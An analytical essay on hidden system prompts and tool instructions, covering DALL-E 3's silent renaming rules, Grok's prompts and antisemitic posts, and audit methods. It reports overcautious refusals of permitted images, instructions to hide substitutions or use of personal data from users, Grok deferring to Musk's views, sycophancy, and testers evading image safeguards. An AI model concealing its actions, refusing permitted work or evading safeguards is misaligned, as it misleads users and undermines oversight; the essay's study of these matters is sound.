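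Legal caution is a plausible motive, but neither date matches a copyright term. In February 2024, American works published before 1929 were free to copy. Many other countries count 70 years from the artist's death, which put Klimt's paintings in the public domain decades ago. Copyright also generally protects particular works, not styles. There may have been practical reasons for the dates, though these are guesses too. A wide margin may have helped because a model can probably identify a painter as having worked after 1912 even when it can't determine whether the painter is still alive. A fixed year may have been chosen so that the model doesn't have to subtract 100 from the current date.

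### Politicians without titles

The October prompt again had two rules for public figures. One told ChatGPT not to create pictures of them and to recommend other ideas. The other told it to make the picture but "silently modify" the description to keep only the person's gender and physique. ChatGPT had to do this even when the user asked for no changes, when it couldn't identify the person, or when the user had misspelled the name (OpenAI's example was "Barake Obema"). Because a title can identify someone, ChatGPT had to call a president a "politician", a king a "public figure" and the Pope a "religious figure". It could keep a name that would only appear as text in the picture, such as on a banner.

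The February version was simpler:

- **Public figures.** ChatGPT was to depict someone of similar gender and physique who didn't look like the person named.
- **Private individuals.** It was to ask the user what they looked like, since it didn't know.
- **Copyrighted characters.** It could not name or describe them, even indirectly. It was to describe a different character in detail, changing the colour, the hair or another defining feature.

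So a request for Snoopy on a skateboard might become a request for a shaggy brown terrier on one. A later ban on Claude drawing known characters leads to a similar substitute, but Claude is supposed to decline openly first.

OpenAI didn't want ChatGPT to tell users about much of this. In the October prompt, OpenAI told it to "make no mention of this policy" when it replaced an artist's name, and in the February prompt, not to discuss copyright policies. A user who asked for an image in Picasso's style therefore learned that ChatGPT couldn't reference him, but not why, or that it could have imitated Van Gogh. A user who asked for the basketball player LeBron James and got a picture of someone else might have concluded that DALL-E 3 was bad at faces. OpenAI may have wanted ChatGPT to avoid arguments about the law, much as Anthropic forbade Claude to judge fair use.

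The secrecy was limited, because users could still click on a picture and read its description. Conitzer and Leben also thought OpenAI hadn't tried very hard to hide the instructions. They argue that openness lets outsiders find faults in such rules and lets companies show one another what precautions they take. They make an exception for rules whose wording would help people get around them. That exception might cover the list of titles, but telling a user about the 1912 cut-off seems unlikely to do harm.

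### When the name is gone but the likeness remains

The early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew public figures even when the request had been rewritten to remove their names. OpenAI illustrates this with three rewritten requests. Kim Jong-un, playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach, became "a political leader"; LeBron James, as a jockey, became "a professional basketball player"; and Nelson Mandela, in a Black Panther suit, became a "well-respected elderly black politician". A phrase as vague as "a famous pop-star" could also produce a public figure, and testers got well-known faces by using suggestive keywords. The Mandela rewrite also left in the Black Panther suit, which belongs to a Marvel character.

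OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and a classifier for finished pictures. It then had GPT-4 write 500 requests for public figures. The early version showed a public figure in 2.5 per cent of the resulting pictures, and the launch version showed none. A harder test used requests from the early trial. The safeguards refused 62.8 per cent of these, and 0.7 per cent still produced a public figure, or roughly 1.9 per cent of the requests that were not refused.

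These are good results for the safeguards as a whole, but they don't measure the effect of the instruction alone. A test also counted as a success if ChatGPT failed to disguise a politician but the classifier caught the picture.

For artists' styles, the system card has only two pictures. One came from the description "A Picasso-inspired cat with abstract features and bright, bold colors", and the other from the same words without "Picasso-inspired". The second description names no artistic movement or medium, so the pictures illustrate the effect of deleting an artist's name, not of having ChatGPT replace it with a careful description.

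This is relevant to whether the procedure protects artists or merely hides the source. The argument that it protects them is that naming an artist is the easiest way to get an imitation. "Cubist oil painting" describes the work of dozens of painters, so the picture is less likely to resemble any one painter's work, and ChatGPT no longer offers imitations of Picasso on request. Human painters are also free to borrow from a movement without permission.

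OpenAI asked ChatGPT to use adjectives that capture key aspects of an artist's style instead of the artist's name. The better ChatGPT follows that instruction, the closer the picture may come to the artist's work. If a painter's style is distinctive, three well-chosen adjectives and a medium could be enough to reproduce it, just as suggestive keywords were enough to produce a famous face. The artist would then also lose the credit, because the description no longer contains a name that a user could look up.

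The procedure also doesn't help artists who object to OpenAI training on their work. Conitzer and Leben cite the copyright lawyer Rebecca Tushnet, who has argued that current US law probably allows such training as long as the copyrighted material doesn't appear in the output. Replacing names fits that view, since it affects only the output.

Substitution therefore probably helps artists who share a style with many others. It is likely to work worst for artists with highly distinctive styles, whose names users have the most reason to type.

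### Studio Ghibli

OpenAI loosened several of these rules in March 2025, when the image generator built into GPT-4o replaced DALL-E 3. It kept refusing requests for living artists' styles, which it called a conservative approach. The announced rule still didn't cover dead artists, and OpenAI didn't mention a cut-off date.

The rules on public figures changed more. With DALL-E, OpenAI had tried to prevent any picture of them. It now allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, which it hoped would help with education, satire and political speech. It still blocked photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and sexual and hateful images, among others. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote that employees of AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules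 for ChatGPT*. The Decoder suspected other motives too, including competition from xAI's permissive Grok 3 and political pressure in the United States.

An opt-out protects only people who know about it and use it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that pictures of public figures had already spread widely online, and that politicians had apparently either chosen not to opt out or never heard of the option.

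Users turned their photos into stills in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. The trend grew after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, demonstrated it, and one user remade a trailer for *The Lord of the Rings*. OpenAI said it blocked the styles of "individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles", according to a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*.

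The distinction is hard to maintain for Ghibli, whose look is closely tied to one director, Hayao Miyazaki. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* quotes Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, as saying that the company's policies prevented images that directly mimic living artists' work, and points out that Miyazaki is alive. Under the stated rule, a request that named Miyazaki should fail, but the user could get much the same picture by naming Ghibli instead. The prompts of 2023 and 2024 had treated studios the same way as individual artists.

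The personal blog post *OpenAI and the Flexible Copyright* notes that ChatGPT at the same time refused anything that hinted at Star Wars, and suggests that OpenAI may prefer to face a smaller company than Disney in court. A less cynical explanation is that requests for Star Wars tend to involve its characters, which copyright can protect, whereas many people who asked for Ghibli images only wanted the style applied to their own photos.

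ChatGPT refused to make Ghibli pictures for some users, citing copyright. The Decoder initially reported this as a new restriction. But in its own tests, some requests failed and others worked, and it suggested that the language model might be producing the warnings by itself.

Figures in OpenAI's addendum on the GPT-4o generator make this plausible. The chat model can refuse to start the image tool, and OpenAI attributes these refusals to the model's safety training. The company measured its safeguards with and without them:

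| Requests | Safeguards | Rule-breaking results | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| From testers trying to get around the rules | Without chat-model refusals | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| From testers trying to get around the rules | With chat-model refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Modelled on real use | Without chat-model refusals | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Modelled on real use | With chat-model refusals | 6.8% | 0.7% |

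On the testers' requests, the chat model's refusals prevented some violations but more than doubled the share of permitted requests that failed. A model that was overcautious about copyright could easily refuse a Ghibli picture that OpenAI allowed. However, the figures cover all kinds of forbidden content, and users would have seen the same thing if the model had been following a hidden instruction only some of the time.

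### Real people since 2025

OpenAI's later rules for real people depend more on consent and harm than on fame. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, as it stood in August 2025, forbids users to edit a picture of a real person without that person's explicit consent, or to create one to impersonate, harass or defraud. OpenAI's October 2025 *Usage policies* also restrict the use of someone's likeness or voice without consent.

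Video had stricter rules. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, did not allow videos of living public figures. It initially allowed videos of dead ones, and users made clips of Tupac Shakur, Bob Ross and Stephen Hawking. OpenAI tightened its rules on dead public figures in October 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*.

By 2026, OpenAI was training a model to do some of what the old prompt had told ChatGPT to do. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons before it draws and has learned to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. When tested on requests designed to break the rules, 6.7 per cent of the pictures made in this mode broke them before any filtering, compared with 22.0 per cent in the ordinary mode. The test covered OpenAI's safety categories, such as sex and violence, so it doesn't show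 how the model handles requests that name an artist.

The 2023 tests would have counted a harmless picture of LeBron James on a horse as a failure. In the September 2026 system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI instead tests for "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", which it groups with religious satire and a few other subjects. With the main model, 1.6 per cent of the hostile requests in that group produced a forbidden picture that reached the user.

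### Borrowed styles in 2026

Neither of the two 2026 system cards mentions artists' styles or copyrighted characters. The clearest public statement of the living-artist rule for pictures dates from March 2025 and may not describe how ChatGPT handles such requests in December 2026.

ChatGPT became stricter about prose in July 2026, when it began refusing requests to imitate famous authors. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, describes a test in which it declined to write in Stephen King's exact style and offered an original scene with "small-town dread" instead. This resembles the Picasso procedure, except that ChatGPT tells the user about the substitution and explains it. Keverenge describes the change as applying to living authors, but Moon (2026), in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, found that it covered dead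 ones too. OpenAI made the change quietly, and it is unclear from the refusals alone whether it came from an instruction or from training.

A new dispute arose in October over ChatGPT's images. *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics* (Landymore, 2026) reported that ChatGPT sometimes added real cartoonists' signatures when users asked for cartoons like those in *The New Yorker*. The journalism site Nieman Lab documented this for more than a dozen professional cartoonists and reproduced it in its own tests, according to *Az OpenAI egyszerűen nem találja a választ a ChatGPT plagizálására*, a Hungarian report by PCWPlus. The artists had not given permission and were not paid.

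The signatures complicate a rule that separates a house style from the styles of individuals. Particular people draw a magazine's cartoons, and the image model had apparently learned their signatures as part of the look. A user could name only the magazine and still get a cartoonist's name in the corner. The picture would then credit the cartoonist for a drawing they never made, whereas the picture from the rewritten Picasso request credits no one.

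Some companies make users responsible for avoiding names. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars all three kinds of name from the prompts, titles and keywords of AI-generated content, along with phrases such as "in the style of" and "inspired by". These names and phrases are easy to spot in a title. But a ban on names would not have prevented the signatures if the user had asked only for a dry, captioned magazine cartoon and the model had supplied the other details.

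Disputes over characters may be the next to reach the courts. Axel Scheffler, who illustrated the children's book *The Gruffalo*, is "seriously considering" legal action after seeing AI-generated pictures showing the monster in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest, according to TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is threatening legal action against AI companies* (November 2026). Scheffler would have a stronger claim over a recognisable Gruffalo than over a picture that only borrowed his drawing style.

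## How to tell an instruction's effect from the model's own behaviour

ChatGPT's refusals to imitate authors could come from an instruction or from training, and the same is true of most of the behaviour that tool instructions cover. To find out which, an outsider has to compare two situations that differ in as few ways as possible.

### Four comparisons

| Comparison | What it can show | What can spoil it |
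|---|---|---|
| The same model with and without an instruction | Whether that text changes this model's behaviour | Other hidden text stays in place, or training has already taught the behaviour |
| One instruction given to several models | How far the effect depends on the model | Each model may have a hidden prompt of its own |
| One product before and after a prompt change | What changed for real users | The company may update the model at the same time |
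| The consumer app against the API | How much everything around the model matters in total | The API may add text too, or run a different version of the model |

The most direct test is to remove the instruction and keep everything else the same. The researcher sends the same requests with and without it, several times each, because a model's answers can vary between runs. If the behaviour changes reliably, the instruction caused the change, at least in that context. If nothing changes, the instruction may never have worked, or the company may have since trained the model to behave that way without it.

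Suppose a company requires its assistant to search the web before naming an officeholder. It then releases a new model, which it has trained to search more, and deletes the rule. These invented figures give the share of such questions for which each model searches:

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 40% |
| New model | 92% | 85% |

The rule added 50 percentage points to the old model's search rate and would add 7 to the new one's. Someone who watches only the product sees the rate fall from 90 to 85 per cent and may wrongly conclude that the rule hardly mattered. Anthropic created the same difficulty when it dropped the suggested number of searches for Claude Fable 5.1, because it changed the model and the text together.

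In one real case, OpenAI banned Codex from mentioning goblins because of a habit from training, as the company's *Where the goblins came from* explains. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of traffic but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, according to *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026). Relative to traffic, goblins were therefore nearly 80 times as common with that personality as without it. The personality's prompt does not seem to be the only cause, because mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples generated without the prompt. A reward signal had favoured creature words during training, and the habit had spread. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. OpenAI found the cause after GPT-5.5's training had begun, so it used an instruction to suppress the habit.

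Researchers can't always remove an instruction completely. Jahani and colleagues, for example, could only suppress the rewriting of DALL-E 3 prompts, not turn it off.

Giving the same instruction to several models shows whether the wording alone is enough to change behaviour. If only one model reacts, something about that model must contribute. Each model also needs a run without the instruction, or the researcher will mistake the model's existing behaviour for an effect of the instruction. Companies also write prompts to suit their own models, which complicated the experiment that gave Codex's prompt to Claude.

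A comparison over time describes a product that people actually used, but companies rarely change one thing at a time. They also use prompts to patch faults in models. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly, according to Neumann and colleagues. A researcher comparing ChatGPT before and after the change that week could have attributed the improvement to the model when it came from the prompt. The best remedy is to restore the old text and see whether the old behaviour returns. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it removed lines from Claude Code's prompt one by one to find what had hurt its coding.

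Comparing the app with the API can't isolate the effect of a single instruction, because the two differ in many other ways. The app may add a core prompt, tool instructions, memory and content filters, and the API may also contain hidden text. When Willison used the API to give GPT-5 a system prompt telling it to speak French, the model could still give the current date, and did so in French, so the new prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

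### Grok and the media, Grok and Musk

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's company, instructed Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased. Grok also tended to look up Musk's opinions, though no known instruction told it to. There is therefore less evidence that the prompt caused these searches than that it caused any distrust of the media, though critics could easily attribute both to it.

xAI developed the instruction in stages. In May, its published prompt for the Grok bot on X already included the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", as Techyes reported. In early July, xAI told the bot to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Fortune (2025) dates the change to Monday 7 July, but The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports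 that the line about political incorrectness was in place by 6 July. The wording of the media instruction is certain because xAI published it, and Grok 4 later recited a nearly identical line.

An instruction's effect is hard to establish. *New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the July prompt, it answered that data associated the left with more violent incidents.

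By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues, according to a *Times* passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). This is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's politics, provided the reporters used the same model throughout. It does not show what the media instruction did on its own, because xAI had changed other lines too.

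On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Willison first suspected the instructions about media bias and political incorrectness. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed other text. It said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI removed parts of the prompt in experiments and traced the behaviour to three passages. One described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people. Another instructed it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

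xAI used the right method and had access to the complete system, but it did not publish the results, so its explanation rests on its word. Its later actions are at least consistent with that explanation. It removed the three passages and extended the media instruction, so that Grok was now to assume that X users were biased as well, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

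The prompt may also be only part of the cause. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to the system prompt would not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If he is right, xAI's training had left Grok unusually susceptible to such a change. Giving the three passages to several models would test this.

Just after Grok 4's release on 9 July, people noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. *Grok* (Willison, 2025) describes a test that asked Grok for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". At least two other people saw it search for Musk's views, but in another user's run it looked for its own earlier statements and chose "Palestine". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok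 also searched for his views on abortion and immigration, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango.

Grok readily recited its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. Willison guessed that the model connected three facts: it was Grok, xAI had built it, and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, saying that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align with the company.

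xAI's account describes the steps that Grok took but not why it had learned to take them. Training is the likely source, although xAI did not identify anything in the training that would explain the habit. The prompt may have helped indirectly. It named xAI as Grok's maker, and it told Grok to look for a range of sources if a controversial question needed a search. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, the model ran five searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. A further test could keep the original question and remove the company's name from the prompt.

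xAI dealt with the habit by telling Grok to form its views independently. This does not mean that an instruction had caused the problem, any more than the goblin ban means that OpenAI had once asked for goblins.

### Why asking the model is weak evidence

Grok seems to have recited its prompt accurately, but the prompt contained no instruction that explained the searches for Musk. Even if a prompt contains a relevant rule, the model can't simply look up whether the rule changed its answer. Suppose a prompt contains a rule to be brief and the model writes a short reply. If the user asks why the reply was short, the model will probably cite the rule, even if it would have been just as brief without it. The model generates this explanation as new text rather than reading it from a log of what produced the reply.

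A model may also agree with whatever cause the user suggests. An anonymous user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt, and the model said it was unable to show it. The user then asked whether the prompt explicitly told it not to, and the model answered "Yes." Willison later noted that the cause might have been an interface fault that kept the tags used in the prompt from displaying.

Some of a model's explanations for its own behaviour come from outside the model. After the antisemitic posts, the Grok account told a user that xAI had fixed a bug involving "deprecated code". This matched the company's statement, but the explanation could have come from that statement or directly from xAI, so the match is not additional evidence that it is correct.

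The prompt can also distort the model's explanation of its behaviour. *AISPA*, an audit of system prompts by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes a commercial product whose developer told the model never to reveal that it was using a person's information, and to work that information into replies "without explanation". A model that follows these instructions will mislead a user who asks why a reply seems so personal. Willison uses an OpenAI model to summarise changes to Claude's prompts because Claude's own prompt might influence its summary.

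Distinctive wording from an instruction that reappears in the model's output is better evidence of the instruction's effect than the model's own explanation. In the hedgehog test, Claude offered an axolotl on a skateboard because Anthropic's example contained one.

### Do users know that system prompts exist?

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people for their 2026 study. Of these, 43.1 per cent said they knew that system prompts existed, 45 per cent had suspected something of the kind, and 11.9 per cent had been unaware.

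The general public probably knows less than the participants, about 44 per cent of whom used AI daily or more often and only 9 per cent monthly or less. Participants also read an explanation of system prompts in the survey, which may have led some to say they had already suspected what it described.

Users can know that a prompt exists without knowing what it contains. After an assistant refused an innocent request, one participant wanted to see the prompt to find out what was limiting the assistant. Without the text, this user couldn't tell whether the refusal came from an instruction, the model's own behaviour or a separate filter.

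### Position is Power

In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann, Zafar and colleagues tested whether models treat information about a user differently when it appears in a system prompt. They used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist", "Christian" or "Black". Each model wrote about all 50 groups for each type of user. The researchers identified the user in the system prompt in some tests and in the user's message in others.

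A separate program scored how negative each text was. For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score for any type of user from the highest. If a description of centrists scored 0.1 for one type of user and 0.6 for another, with the rest in between, the range was 0.5. They averaged these ranges over all the groups, then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts:

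| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

A positive figure means that descriptions varied more between types of user when information about the user was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The figure was positive for five of the six models, and the difference was larger for each company's larger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". The model described centrists neutrally when the user's message gave the same information.

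The researchers also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as allocating organs for transplant. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when a Black user gave their race in a message, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt gave it. In the second answer, it also switched into an imitation of Black American speech. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four cases form six pairs, and here only B and C are reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings would score 1.

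However, the two conditions differed in more than position. The user's message only gave an identity, as in "I am a socialist", while the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That extra instruction could explain much of the difference, including the hostile description of centrists and the imitation of dialect. A cleaner test would put the same sentences in both places.

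The study still shows that the kind of text users normally can't see can change both the tone of an answer and the outcome of a decision. It gives weaker evidence that the text's position caused these changes. The researchers wrote the prompts, so the results don't show how biased any commercial product is. Any hidden prompts the companies had added to the APIs also stayed in place throughout.

### Consequences for audits

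An audit through an API can miss what the public sees. xAI, for example, offered businesses an "Unprompted Grok" without the political instructions it used on X. The Decoder reports that this version's answers to the *Times*'s questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. An auditor who tested only that version could have called Grok politically moderate even though users of X got less neutral answers.

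Supplying the published prompts would bring an API test closer to the app, but those prompts may be incomplete. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July on a passage about offending people that was not in its published prompts. An auditor who tested Grok with those prompts could have found no antisemitism and cleared the product.

Researchers who study an app can make the opposite mistake. If they had measured the politics of the Grok bot on X and reported the result as a property of the model, they would have attributed the effect of a few sentences in the system prompt to xAI's training. A developer might then have decided against using the model in a business product, where those sentences would never appear.

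Many products contain instructions from more than one company. Suppose a clinic uses a health assistant that a software firm built on another company's model. The clinic and both firms may each have added a prompt. If the assistant treats some patients worse than others, the software firm can remove its own instructions and test again, but it can't remove text that the model's maker adds. The 2025 study cites this limited view of the instructions as a reason to include system prompts in audits.

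Auditors can at least state exactly what they tested. A finding about "the Grok bot on X on 11 July 2025, with web search on" is narrower than one about "Grok", but more likely to be true. If they also run the same questions through the API with and without the system prompt, they can estimate how much of the behaviour depends on it.

Lin and colleagues audited the text of leaked or published prompts from 88 products, without testing the models. They labelled instructions as protecting users or working against them. A language model proposed the labels, trained annotators checked them, and three experts had to agree on every negative one. The audit produced 2,346 protective labels and 74 negative ones, and 34 of the products (38.6 per cent) had at least one negative label. The most common negative instructions included ones for coding agents and similar tools to carry out a plan without first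 asking the user.

Such an audit can reveal an instruction to deceive users, and finding one is useful whether or not the model always obeys it. The totals are harder to interpret. Between 2024 and 2025, the average number of protective labels per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4, but the average prompt also grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000. Protective labels per 1,000 characters therefore fell from about 1.7 to at most 1.3. A company might also need few protective instructions if its model behaves well without them, so a short prompt doesn't necessarily mean an unsafe product.

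### Arguments about publishing tool instructions

Publishing system prompts makes companies easier to hold to account. In the summer of 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for more than two weeks. Anthropic added a notice to Claude's prompt with the dates and an instruction to describe the dispute fairly, without personal opinions. Because the prompt is public, anyone can check how Anthropic asked Claude to talk about a dispute that involved the company. Tool instructions deserve similar scrutiny because they influence which sources an assistant reads and which people it draws.

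Published tool definitions can also serve as documentation. When Anthropic released two features for Claude in 2025 with little more than short announcements, Willison had to reverse engineer them to learn what they did. He could have learned much of this from the tool definitions, had they been published. They would not replace a manual, and Anthropic has a better arrangement for Claude Code, which looks up its own documentation when users ask about its features.

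Researchers also need the text of the system prompt to repeat a test under the same conditions, and to tell whether a product changed because of its model or its instructions.

The main argument for secrecy is that people could use the text to get around safeguards. In the 2026 survey by Neumann and colleagues, 72.5 per cent of participants considered security risks a valid reason not to publish, and 57 per cent considered misuse a valid reason. Even so, 89 per cent wanted some transparency, at least in certain situations. When choosing what should be disclosed, participants picked the complete prompt only 27 per cent of the time and a summary 23 per cent of the time.

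Revealing details such as the exact phrases that trigger a filter is a real risk, but that risk is a weaker reason to hide rules about citations or answer length. Secrecy also works poorly when outsiders can extract the prompt, because determined attackers get the text while ordinary users and many researchers do not.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep prompts secret, since a good prompt takes time to write and a competitor could copy it. But OpenAI and Google publish the prompts of their coding agents in a very competitive market, so the commercial harm can't always be large enough to rule out publishing.

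When a prompt changes often, an old published version can mislead readers about the current product. Willison suggested that xAI automatically publish each new version when it goes live. That would be harder for prompts that a program assembles for each session, but a company could publish the parts and the conditions for including them, as developers of open-source agents already do.

Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review prompts confidentially before release and certify those that meet a standard. This would protect trade secrets and still expose deceptive instructions. However, other researchers would not be able to read the prompts, and a certificate could soon be out of date.

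### What companies and governments require

Companies make commitments on this subject voluntarily, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not committed to publishing their full prompts. xAI went further in May 2025 by committing to publish Grok's prompts. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do", in a post that Willison quotes but that has since disappeared. xAI's published collection is incomplete and out of date.

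Governments have focused on disclosure to regulators and public buyers. Under the European Union's code of practice, companies give the authorities model reports that include the system prompt, but these need not become public. In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires vendors to be transparent about ideological judgements, which they can do by disclosing the system prompt or by providing specifications, evaluations or other documents. Neither measure requires a company to show its tool instructions to ordinary users.

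People who write prompts can also face legal consequences for their contents. Lin and colleagues cite a Shanghai court that sentenced two developers to prison over an AI companion app. The developers had written and modified its system prompts to bypass the model's ethical limits and produce prohibited content for profit.
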